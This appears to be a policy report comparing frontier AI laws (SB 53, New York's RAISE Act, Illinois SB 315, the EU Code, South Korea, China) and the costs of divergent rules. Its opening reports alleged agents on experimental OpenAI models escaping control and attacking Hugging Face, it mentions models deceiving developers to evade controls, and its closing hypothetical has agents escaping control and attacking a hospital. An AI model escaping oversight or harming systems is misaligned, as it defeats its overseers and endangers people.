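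The state's biggest case so far shows how narrow SB 53 is. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out the attack over about two and a half days in July. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, so an attack that harms only computers may not qualify. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only with evidence that it materially increases catastrophic risk.

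California added two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from performing covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws regulate auditors but add no general duty for frontier developers to hire them. Connecticut and Virginia already had frameworks of this kind, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI supported both bills.

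The governor, Gavin Newsom, also ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Other new laws strengthen California's rules on identifying AI-generated material and prohibit removing digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

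New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially stricter than California's law, but amendments brought the two closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can apply to developers with no office there. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says developers will have to file disclosures as well as publish documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports fines of up to $1 million per violation.

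The two laws still differ on how quickly developers must report incidents. Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. The laws could diverge further, because New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write more rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

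Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Large developers will also need an independent audit every year. The audit rules cover the auditor's access, how long companies keep the records and what they publish (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

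*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) argues that the three states have built a "coherent compliance regime", to which California contributed transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. This is broadly right about definitions and scope but somewhat overstates the coherence of the rest, since a developer will have three agencies to report to and at least two deadlines for the same incident.

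### Attempts at a federal override

Congress had not overridden these state laws by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a large budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to narrow or roll back legislation. The order did not stop New York or Illinois. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to obey SB 53.

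Two drafts in Congress would change this by replacing state rules with federal ones that are in some respects stricter. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers of frontier models would have to be assessed by independent organisations that a federal body licenses. A draft from Senate negotiators would also override state laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

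Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think a federal standard has become possible.

The federal government's arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, therefore treats the result as a licensing system in practice. An unpublished, discretionary process is harder for developers to plan for than even a demanding statute.

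### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets three kinds of duties, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance for systems in sensitive fields. A developer of general-purpose models could be subject to all three. The safety duties depend on a threshold of at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, which the government set by decree, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Compute alone may not determine whether a model is covered, because the science ministry can also consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk.

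In South Korea, a company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. These duties broadly resemble those in the EU's upper tier, but South Korea does not require a public framework or set a deadline in days for reporting an incident.

South Korea's sanctions are also far milder. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A company that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the failure. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Officials may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI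 safety rules, first in world*. The US International Trade Administration notes an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

South Korea requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country, and may require the same of a company that the ministry has fined for defying an order. The EU also requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in a member state.

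### China, Japan and the United Kingdom

China regulates services and has no compute threshold. Its interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use such tools only internally. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a provider needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. It must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent outputs that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

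Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label generated content, with one label that users can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Several departments write China's AI rules jointly, which helps keep overall policy consistent, but their separate roles in daily oversight can raise costs for companies, according to the University of Turku comparison.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. The United Kingdom still has no statute on general-purpose models and leaves them to its existing regulators. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

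### Which models cross the thresholds

Developers can estimate training compute with a formula: compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

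Take one model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, and another with a trillion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

- smaller model: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- larger model: 6 × 10¹² × (4 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In the EU, both models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so their developers face the full set of duties unless the Commission accepts that a model poses no systemic risk. In California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, the smaller model reaches only about a quarter of the threshold, so its developer would have no frontier duties there unless it had also trained a model above the threshold. The larger model exceeds all these thresholds, but in the American states the main duties still depend on its developer's revenue. China's rules cover both models if they power a public service, but not if they are used only in the laboratory.

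The formula covers only the main training run. It omits later work such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP through reinforcement learning, the developer of the smaller model would need another 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.2 times the original training. If the model wrote each token once and learned from it once, at a total of about eight operations per active parameter, this would take almost 48 trillion tokens. That is a lot of reinforcement learning, but a developer close to the threshold would need much less to cross it.

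The formula also omits abandoned training runs, the extra computation needed to process long texts, and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The preamble to the EU's Act also counts synthetic data generation. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model in the EU and California.

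Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the smaller model, that threshold would be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

None of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model given an hour to reason can solve problems it would fail in a minute, so two models with the same training compute can have quite different capabilities.

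### Three kinds of difference

Some of these rules require the same work in different formats. Both the EU's Code and SB 53 call for a document that sets out risk thresholds, safeguards, security measures and who is responsible. The AI Office receives the full version in confidence, while California requires the company to publish it on its website but lets it remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A developer can write one long document and cut it for publication. It still has to check that each version contains everything the local law requires, but it does not have to test the model again.

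In other cases the duty is the same but the level or the deadline differs, as with the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and with incident reports. Suppose that in 2027 a frontier model materially contributes to a disaster that kills 60 people, and the danger has passed by the time its developer finds out. The developer has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, ten days to tell the AI Office if it follows the Code, and 15 days to tell California. It can meet every deadline by reporting to everyone within 72 hours, but it would then be filing before it understands what happened. If the model had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the EU's two-day limit would come first.

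The rules also differ on what counts as an incident. If thieves stole a model's parameters and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 counts the theft of parameters as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting more than the law requires, although its lawyers may advise against voluntary disclosure.

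The texts compared here contain no clear example of one government forbidding what another demands of general-purpose models, which would be a more serious conflict. Most of them call for testing, documentation and reporting, and a company can do more of these to satisfy one government without breaking another's laws. The labelling rules are also compatible, because a file can carry both China's visible label and the machine-readable marks that the EU requires.

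Chinese law comes closest to conflicting with Western rules. A model that satisfies China's censorship rules would be a poor product in Europe or America, but no Western law stops a company from offering a different version in China. A harder conflict could arise if the EU's AI Office demanded data that a Chinese developer stores in China. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give such data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. Whether the AI Office counts as such a body is debatable, and the Chinese government could remove the conflict by approving the transfer.

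Congress could also create conflict with the states by passing a law that contradicted some of their rules and left others in place. The two drafts would prevent much of this by overriding the state laws.

### Measuring how far the texts diverge

The most systematic comparison comes from Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares eleven AI rulebooks from around the world by matching their 744 individual requirements to the OECD's principles.

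Fritz and Giardini (2024) found in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* that the eleven rulebooks give different weight to the principles. Governments also use different legal means to implement the same principle. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy areas per OECD Principle* (2024) counted ten policy areas that they draw on. More than half of the requirements concern either regulatory compliance and transparency or design and testing standards. Requirements on consumer protection, data governance and content moderation are less common. In a summary for the economics site ProMarket, Fritz and Giardini concluded that governments agree on principles but differ in how they implement them.

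The study is good evidence that a common set of principles does not produce common rules, but weaker evidence about the requirements a frontier developer faces today. It counts a short notice to users and a months-long safety evaluation as one requirement each, and it dates from June 2024, before SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law, the Korean and Japanese acts and the EU's Code of Practice existed.

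Nizza (2025) used language-analysis software to compare European and American AI rules, and concluded that they rest on "structurally incommensurable legal grammars". Such methods detect differences in vocabulary and structure, but they cannot show whether a company has to do different work. Two laws can require the same safety test in very different language. They can also use the same wording but have different requirements, as with the shared definition of an AI system.

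*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) instead offers a taxonomy for comparing AI regulations across countries and over time, on the grounds that a detailed study of any one law soon goes out of date. A taxonomy makes comparisons more consistent, but it does not by itself measure how much two laws differ. For developers, a more useful figure would be the share of tests and documents prepared for one regulator that another would accept or could use. Neither Digital Policy Alert's count nor Nizza's text comparison provides this figure.

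## How far the forums shaped these laws

Many duties in these laws resemble promises that companies made in Seoul or actions that the G7 recommended. That alone does not show that legislators took them from there. Four kinds of evidence help to separate influence from coincidence:

- the law, its preamble or an official report behind it cites the forum's text;
- the law repeats the forum's wording, especially if the wording is unusual;
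- the forum's text came early enough for the drafters to use it;
- the drafters say where they got the idea.

Timing, similar wording and citations can all mislead as evidence that a forum shaped a law. The fact that a law came after a forum's text is weak evidence, because so many texts on AI appeared in 2023 and 2024. Two texts can match because both copied a third. Drafters may cite an international text to make a domestic choice look less controversial, or leave out a source that would annoy legislators whose votes they need. Even clear proof of copying does not show that the law would have been different without the forum.

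A forum's influence on a law can reasonably be called documented if the law or its drafting papers cite the forum or repeat its distinctive wording, probable if several weaker signs suggest it, and plausible if only the dates and general content fit. The influence of the OECD's definition of an AI system is easily documented, since legislators copied the definition and the preamble to the EU's law explains why.

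### From Seoul to the EU's Code of Practice

The Seoul commitments use the word "intolerable" for risks above a company's threshold. Six months later, the independent experts drafting the EU's Code used the same word in their first draft, published in November 2024. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary on that draft by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a passage in which the experts ask developers to define tiers of risk. The tiers had to include at least one at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

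*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) contains a closer match to the Seoul commitments. It lets developers remove details from a public report if those details would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to any societal benefit". The Seoul commitments contain the same phrase, with "the" in place of "any". Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

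Later versions of the Code used less of the borrowed wording. The second draft had already replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable", and the final Code of July 2025 uses the term "acceptance criteria". But much of the substance remained. Signatories must define tiers of risk in their frameworks, describe the safeguards for each tier, and state who is responsible. They must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model. Companies had promised in Seoul to explain much the same things.

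The final Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, opens with ten recitals, where a reader would expect to see this history acknowledged, but they mention neither Seoul nor the G7. The experts who led the drafting wrote in an accompanying statement that the chapter could be "a starting point for global standards", so they were thinking more about the Code's influence on others than about its sources.

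Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires codes of practice to take "international approaches" into account, and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats this among its principles. Its examples are standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting bodies, not summit texts. According to CSIS, other countries' AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO were invited to the drafting as observers, and all the major technology companies took part. The companies had their own reasons to favour the code's format, which they had already accepted in Seoul.

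Seoul's influence on the drafts is therefore documented, and its influence on the final Code is at least probable.

### From Seoul to California

The evidence that the forums shaped SB 53 is weaker. The statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), do not mention any international forum. They credit a state working group with "sound principles for policy" and describe safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had established voluntarily. The legislature made frameworks mandatory because not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

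The legislature's analysts did not mention any of the forums as a source either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that the bill drew inspiration from the EU's AI Act, the working group's report and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", but it meant safety practices that Californian developers had designed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

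The forums' texts do appear in the working group's earlier report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It cites the Seoul commitments when discussing public transparency, and both those commitments and the Hiroshima code when discussing how to protect a model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. But the report uses these texts mainly to show that others had reached similar conclusions, and adds that existing approaches do not fully address crucial elements of transparency.

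SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". The same phrase appears in the working group's report, in the Seoul commitments, and in the pledges that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, ten months before Seoul. The Seoul commitments repeated an American phrase, and California could have taken it from any of the earlier texts.

The summits' scientific report had a clearer influence. Bommasani and colleagues write that they "build directly upon" the first full edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report. They say it divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and finds growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". SB 53's findings warn of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and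 loss of control. The committee's analysts also cite the scientific report repeatedly. Although the report makes no recommendations, it helped supply the reasons for the state law. The summits' political declarations had no visible influence on the law.

The timing also suggests that California's law did not originate in Seoul. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before companies made their promises at the Seoul summit. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut the model down.

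| Element | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company publishes it | Company sends it to the AI Office | Company publishes it |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Tiers of risk and acceptance criteria | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| If safeguards fall short | Do not develop or deploy | Add safeguards and assess again | No fixed rule; the company must follow its own framework |
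| Outsiders | Explain their role | Explain their role; independent evaluation, with exceptions | Explain the role of outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Reinforces existing EU protection | Protection from retaliation |

California thus left out the strongest promise made in Seoul, the one to stop.

### The Hiroshima code in Europe, Japan and elsewhere

The best evidence that the G7 influenced these laws is in the preamble to the EU's AI Act. Recital 110 lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", and much of the list follows the G7's Hiroshima code almost word for word. Both lists include the awkward phrase "risks from models of making copies of themselves" and end with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". The timing is also consistent with influence, since the G7 published its code just over a month before EU negotiators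 reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023.

Part of this list also came from the White House pledges of July 2023, which mention weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication in similar terms, but not the chain reaction. Most likely, the G7 expanded the American list and the EU then copied the G7's version. The European Commission had taken part in both negotiations, so EU officials already had the text.

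A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties by itself. The recital still mattered for the Code of Practice, which had to specify the systemic risks that developers must assess. In the second draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues explained that they chose those risks partly by considering whether "major international frameworks and guidance" sufficiently recognised them. They named the Hiroshima code first, then the interim version of the summits' scientific report, a UN advisory body's report and an OECD paper.

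The drafters departed from the Hiroshima code on at least one point, though. Their second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of five systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The final Code lists four such risks, and discrimination is not among them, although the G7's list had included bias and discrimination.

CSIS wrote in 2024 that the AI Act "is inspired by" the G7's Hiroshima code. That cannot be true of the whole Act, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the G7 finished its code. The claim is defensible only for parts of the Act's preamble and its chapter on general-purpose models.

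In the AI Guidelines for Business, issued in April 2024, two Japanese ministries explicitly ask developers of advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima code. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 also requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. But the business guidelines are not binding, and Japan itself led the Hiroshima process, so its use of the code shows that the government took its own initiative seriously rather than that the G7 changed its position.

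It is hard to find a rule that any other country in the Hiroshima Friends Group adopted because of the process. Perhaps the most interesting possibility is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. The Act requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a system's life. Both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments recommend this, but so do the EU's AI Act and ordinary risk management. Without a citation or shared wording, the forums' influence here is only plausible.

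### Duties that came from somewhere else

Several of the most demanding duties, including the EU's copyright rules, have no clear origin in the forums. The Hiroshima code asks developers to protect intellectual property but does not mention a copyright policy or a public summary of training data, both of which the EU requires. The policy requirement builds on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets rightsholders forbid the use of their work for data mining. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues cite the relevant article of the directive. The summary requirement goes back to the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which demanded a summary of copyrighted training data. In 2024, California passed a separate law on disclosing training data.

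Whistleblower protection also has older roots. Bommasani and colleagues based their discussion on the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and a survey of existing protections in several jurisdictions. They also mention a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for a "right to warn". The EU has had a general whistleblower directive since 2019. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, notes that the Seoul commitments do not mention whistleblowers. In this case the forums followed the legislators. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers in November 2026, more than a year after California enacted its protections.

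Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Seoul commitments contains a compute threshold. According to CSIS, most American state bills take theirs from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. But the EU chose a lower figure. The summits may have contributed to the idea behind the number. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the EU uses the same phrase to define the capabilities that create systemic risk. However, people working on AI policy were already using similar phrases in the summer of 2023, so this match is much weaker evidence than the one in Recital 110.

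The G7 code and the AI summits came too late to shape China's filing system, whose rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, before the G7 had finished its code and before the first summit. The rules extended Chinese practice on algorithms and on online services that can influence public opinion. The government had required security assessments for such services since 2018.

### Rival explanations

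The strongest alternative to crediting the Seoul commitments is that governments at Seoul and legislators in California both copied the leading developers' own policies. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's letter to California's legislature supporting SB 53 said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

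This explains the origin of the idea better than the spread of the practice. Of the twelve companies that have published frameworks, nine did so after the Seoul summit, several of them in the days before the Paris deadline. Even the early frameworks were partly connected to the summits, because the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley meeting. By 2025 California's legislature could call frameworks an industry best practice, which would have been harder to say when only three companies had one. Some of the nine may have been preparing for EU regulation, but the timing suggests that the Paris deadline mattered.

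The second rival explanation is the Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. EU rules can spread because companies apply them worldwide or because other legislatures imitate them. Only imitation would explain why the laws are alike. California provides some direct evidence of it, since the committee's analysts named the AI Act as an inspiration. They also quoted the working group at length on how the EU lets its regulator classify models by measures other than compute.

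But California did not copy the EU's choices very closely. It set a higher compute threshold and covered fewer risks. It also asked its Department of Technology to advise the legislature on changes to the law, rather than letting an agency bring other models under it. The timing also weakens the case for copying, because Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, six months before the EU finished its Code, although amendments continued until September. South Korea also chose the American threshold over the European one. Legislators elsewhere seem to have used EU law more as a source of arguments and a structure to consider than as a text to imitate.

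CSIS rejects the Brussels effect as the main explanation and proposes "coevolution". It argues that the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in several processes between autumn 2023 and 2025, and that ideas moved among them. The published lists of contributors support this:

- Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of the EU group on transparency and copyright.
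- Anka Reuel helped to write the California report and was a vice-chair of the EU group on governance.
- Markus Anderljung reviewed the California draft and was another vice-chair of the governance group.
- Yoshua Bengio reviewed the California draft, chaired the EU group on technical safeguards and led the summits' scientific report.

Coevolution explains why the same phrases recur in texts from different places, but it is hard to test because almost any similarity would fit it. It also partly overlaps with influence from the forums. Bengio, for example, is one of the experts who advised several governments, but California's experts also used the report he led for the summits.

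### Did the forums matter?

Specialists disagree about how much credit the forums deserve. CSIS considers Biden's executive order the first internationally influential document on frontier AI, ahead of anything from Europe, and thinks the summits played a modest part in a wider exchange. It also finds that the state laws that passed mostly mirror what industry was already doing, while stricter proposals failed. If companies' practices determined what legislators could pass, a forum that wrote those practices down may have had little effect on the laws.

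Others see the forums as preparation for binding rules. The earlier CSIS commentary predicted that the various international efforts would "inform one another" and that the EU's Code would gain more weight because of its legal status. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) places the Code after the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and calls it the first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into enforceable measures. This chronology is accurate, but chronology is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence of the forums' influence.

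The forums mostly collected ideas from companies and the US government rather than inventing new duties. They agreed on wording for these ideas and got many governments to endorse them, which made them easier for legislatures to adopt. Whether that counts as shaping a law depends partly on how likely the legislature was to act anyway. California probably would have acted, since it had tried to legislate before the Seoul summit. The EU had already decided to regulate general-purpose models, but its drafters needed a list of risks and a format for safety frameworks at short notice, and the G7 and the Seoul summit had just produced them.

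| Forum | Documented | Probable | Merely plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Definition of an AI system in EU and American law | EU rules on reporting incidents | Its principles as the reason for particular duties on developers |
| G7 | List of risks in the AI Act's preamble; Japan's business guidelines | Choice of systemic risks in the final EU Code | Policies of Friends Group countries |
| AI summits | Wording in drafts of the EU Code; use of the scientific report in California | Format of safety frameworks in the final EU Code; their spread among companies before SB 53 | South Korea's safety duties |

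The evidence of influence is strongest for the OECD, but it concerns a definition that imposes few duties by itself. The G7's influence is clearest in a recital and a set of non-binding guidelines. The summits' influence is harder to prove, but it concerns a more demanding obligation, the safety framework. Almost all of the summits' influence comes from Bletchley and Seoul. The Paris and New Delhi declarations have left no recognisable trace in the laws on general-purpose models.

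## What divergent rules cost a model developer

A company that sells one model in Europe, the United States and South Korea has to satisfy several regulators, even where legislators took their wording from the same texts. The differences between the rules add to its costs, but the amount is hard to find out because critics of divergent rules often quote the cost of complying with a single law.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argued against differing state laws and cited "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. That figure probably comes from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the study as putting the cost of complying with a single law, the EU's AI Act, at up to 17% of what a system costs. If so, the figure in Fortune is an upper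 limit for one European law, calculated before that law had any rules on general-purpose models, and not a typical cost of differences between American state laws.

The cost of divergence is what a developer pays now minus what it would pay if identical, equally strict rules applied everywhere. It excludes that 17%, which companies would still pay if every government adopted the AI Act word for word.

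### Where the extra cost comes from

Developers have to learn each set of rules before they can follow it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the Californian and New York laws cover almost the same companies, but New York's has a few extra qualifiers, including an exemption for accredited universities doing research. A large developer's lawyers have to read both laws closely to find out that these differences hardly matter to their client, and check again whenever either state changes its rules.

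Developers also prepare similar documents more than once. Signatories of the EU's Code send the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). California requires a public report that covers many of the same tests. Many companies publish a document called a system card with a new model. Developers whose system cards already disclose this information would meet the Californian requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so for them the extra work is mostly editing.

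Changing a product to meet divergent rules can cost a developer much more than the paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper on how AI could take over compliance work, distinguishes the administrative cost of paperwork from the substantive cost of re-engineering a product. Divergent rules create substantive costs when a developer has to add a filter, a label or a separate version of its chatbot for one country.

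Divergent rules can also delay a model's release. If one government's process takes longer than the others', the developer can hold back its model everywhere or launch it only in the other countries. In the extreme case, it gives up that country's market and the profits it would have earned there, and people in that country go without the product. These losses do not appear in any compliance budget, so they are the hardest to measure.

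### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose three governments each require 10 units of work from a developer. Six of those units are the same for all three, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the other four are unique to each government.

| Arrangement | Common work | Unique work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does everything separately | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 30 |
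| Each government accepts common work done for another | 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 18 |
| All three adopt one rulebook of the same size | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The divergence cost in this example is 20 units (30 minus 10). Recognizing the common work saves 12 of them. The other eight come from differences in what the governments want, so the developer can avoid them only if the governments agree on what to require. More generally, if *n* governments each require *s* units of work, of which *c* are common, separate compliance takes *ns* units, recognizing the common work reduces this to *c* + *n*(*s* − *c*), and a single rulebook reduces it to *s*.

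The third row depends on the governments agreeing on a rulebook no larger than the ones they had. If they settled their differences by keeping every requirement, the joint rulebook would contain 6 + 12 = 18 units, no better for the developer than recognition. Work for a company that sells in only one of the three countries would rise from 10 units to 18.

A government could also recognise foreign compliance in full and waive its own four unique units. If all three did so, the developer would again face only 10 units, but each government would have waived rules it had thought necessary.

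New York's experience shows that harmonisation can reduce protection as well as compliance costs. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. It also had broader incident reporting and higher fines than the final law. Governor Hochul then negotiated a text much closer to California's, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) recount in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. They conclude that developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of a federal override had predicted. Singer has some stake in the success of California's law because he helped write the report on which it drew, but the shared text supports the conclusion. If complying with each of three such laws cost 10 units, nine of them common to all three, mutual recognition would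 cut the total from 30 units to 12, and full harmonisation would save only two more.

The total of 30 also overstates developers' current costs. The frontier laws of the EU, California and New York do not stop a company from running a test once and describing the result in several documents. Developers can therefore save much of the 12 units without any government's permission. Recognition would help them most where a regulator requires its own test, auditor or form.

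### One version or several

A developer can build one product that meets the strictest rule and sell it everywhere. This saves the cost of a second version, but the developer then bears the burden of complying with that rule even in countries that do not require it.

Suppose a second version of a model costs five units a year to build and maintain, and the strict rule costs the developer two units a year in lost sales in each country that does not require it. If there are two such countries, selling the strict version everywhere loses four units, which is less than the cost of a second version. If there are four, it loses eight, so building a second version for those four countries is cheaper.

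Whether a developer of general-purpose models makes a separate version for one country depends on which part of the product the rule affects. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would train another for a single country. They can more easily keep one model and vary the filters, labels and features around it. Switching off a feature in one country costs very little, so a developer may do that rather than change the feature worldwide. China's censorship rules also favour a separate version.

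Training data is harder to adjust by country, because a developer cannot easily remove a collection of books from a finished model. A company that changes its training data to comply with European copyright rules will therefore tend to change the model it sells everywhere.

In some areas no law is strictest in every respect. The EU's Code covers more kinds of risk than California's law, California requires more publication, and New York has the shorter deadline for most incidents. A developer that wants one worldwide procedure has to combine these requirements, which corresponds to the 18 units in the illustration rather than 10.

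### One incident in four jurisdictions

Incident reporting illustrates these costs well because several regulators want reports on the same event. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). At least five jurisdictions will have such mandates once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

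In a hypothetical case, a large developer has signed the EU's Code and sells a model that exceeds every compute threshold in the EU, California, New York and South Korea. During a test, agents running on the model escape the developer's control and attack a hospital's computers. The hospital restores its systems within hours, but a patient dies because of the failure. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer establishes what happened and confirms that the danger has passed.

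| Jurisdiction | First report due | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The state's new AI office, DIGIT | Probably much the same as in California |
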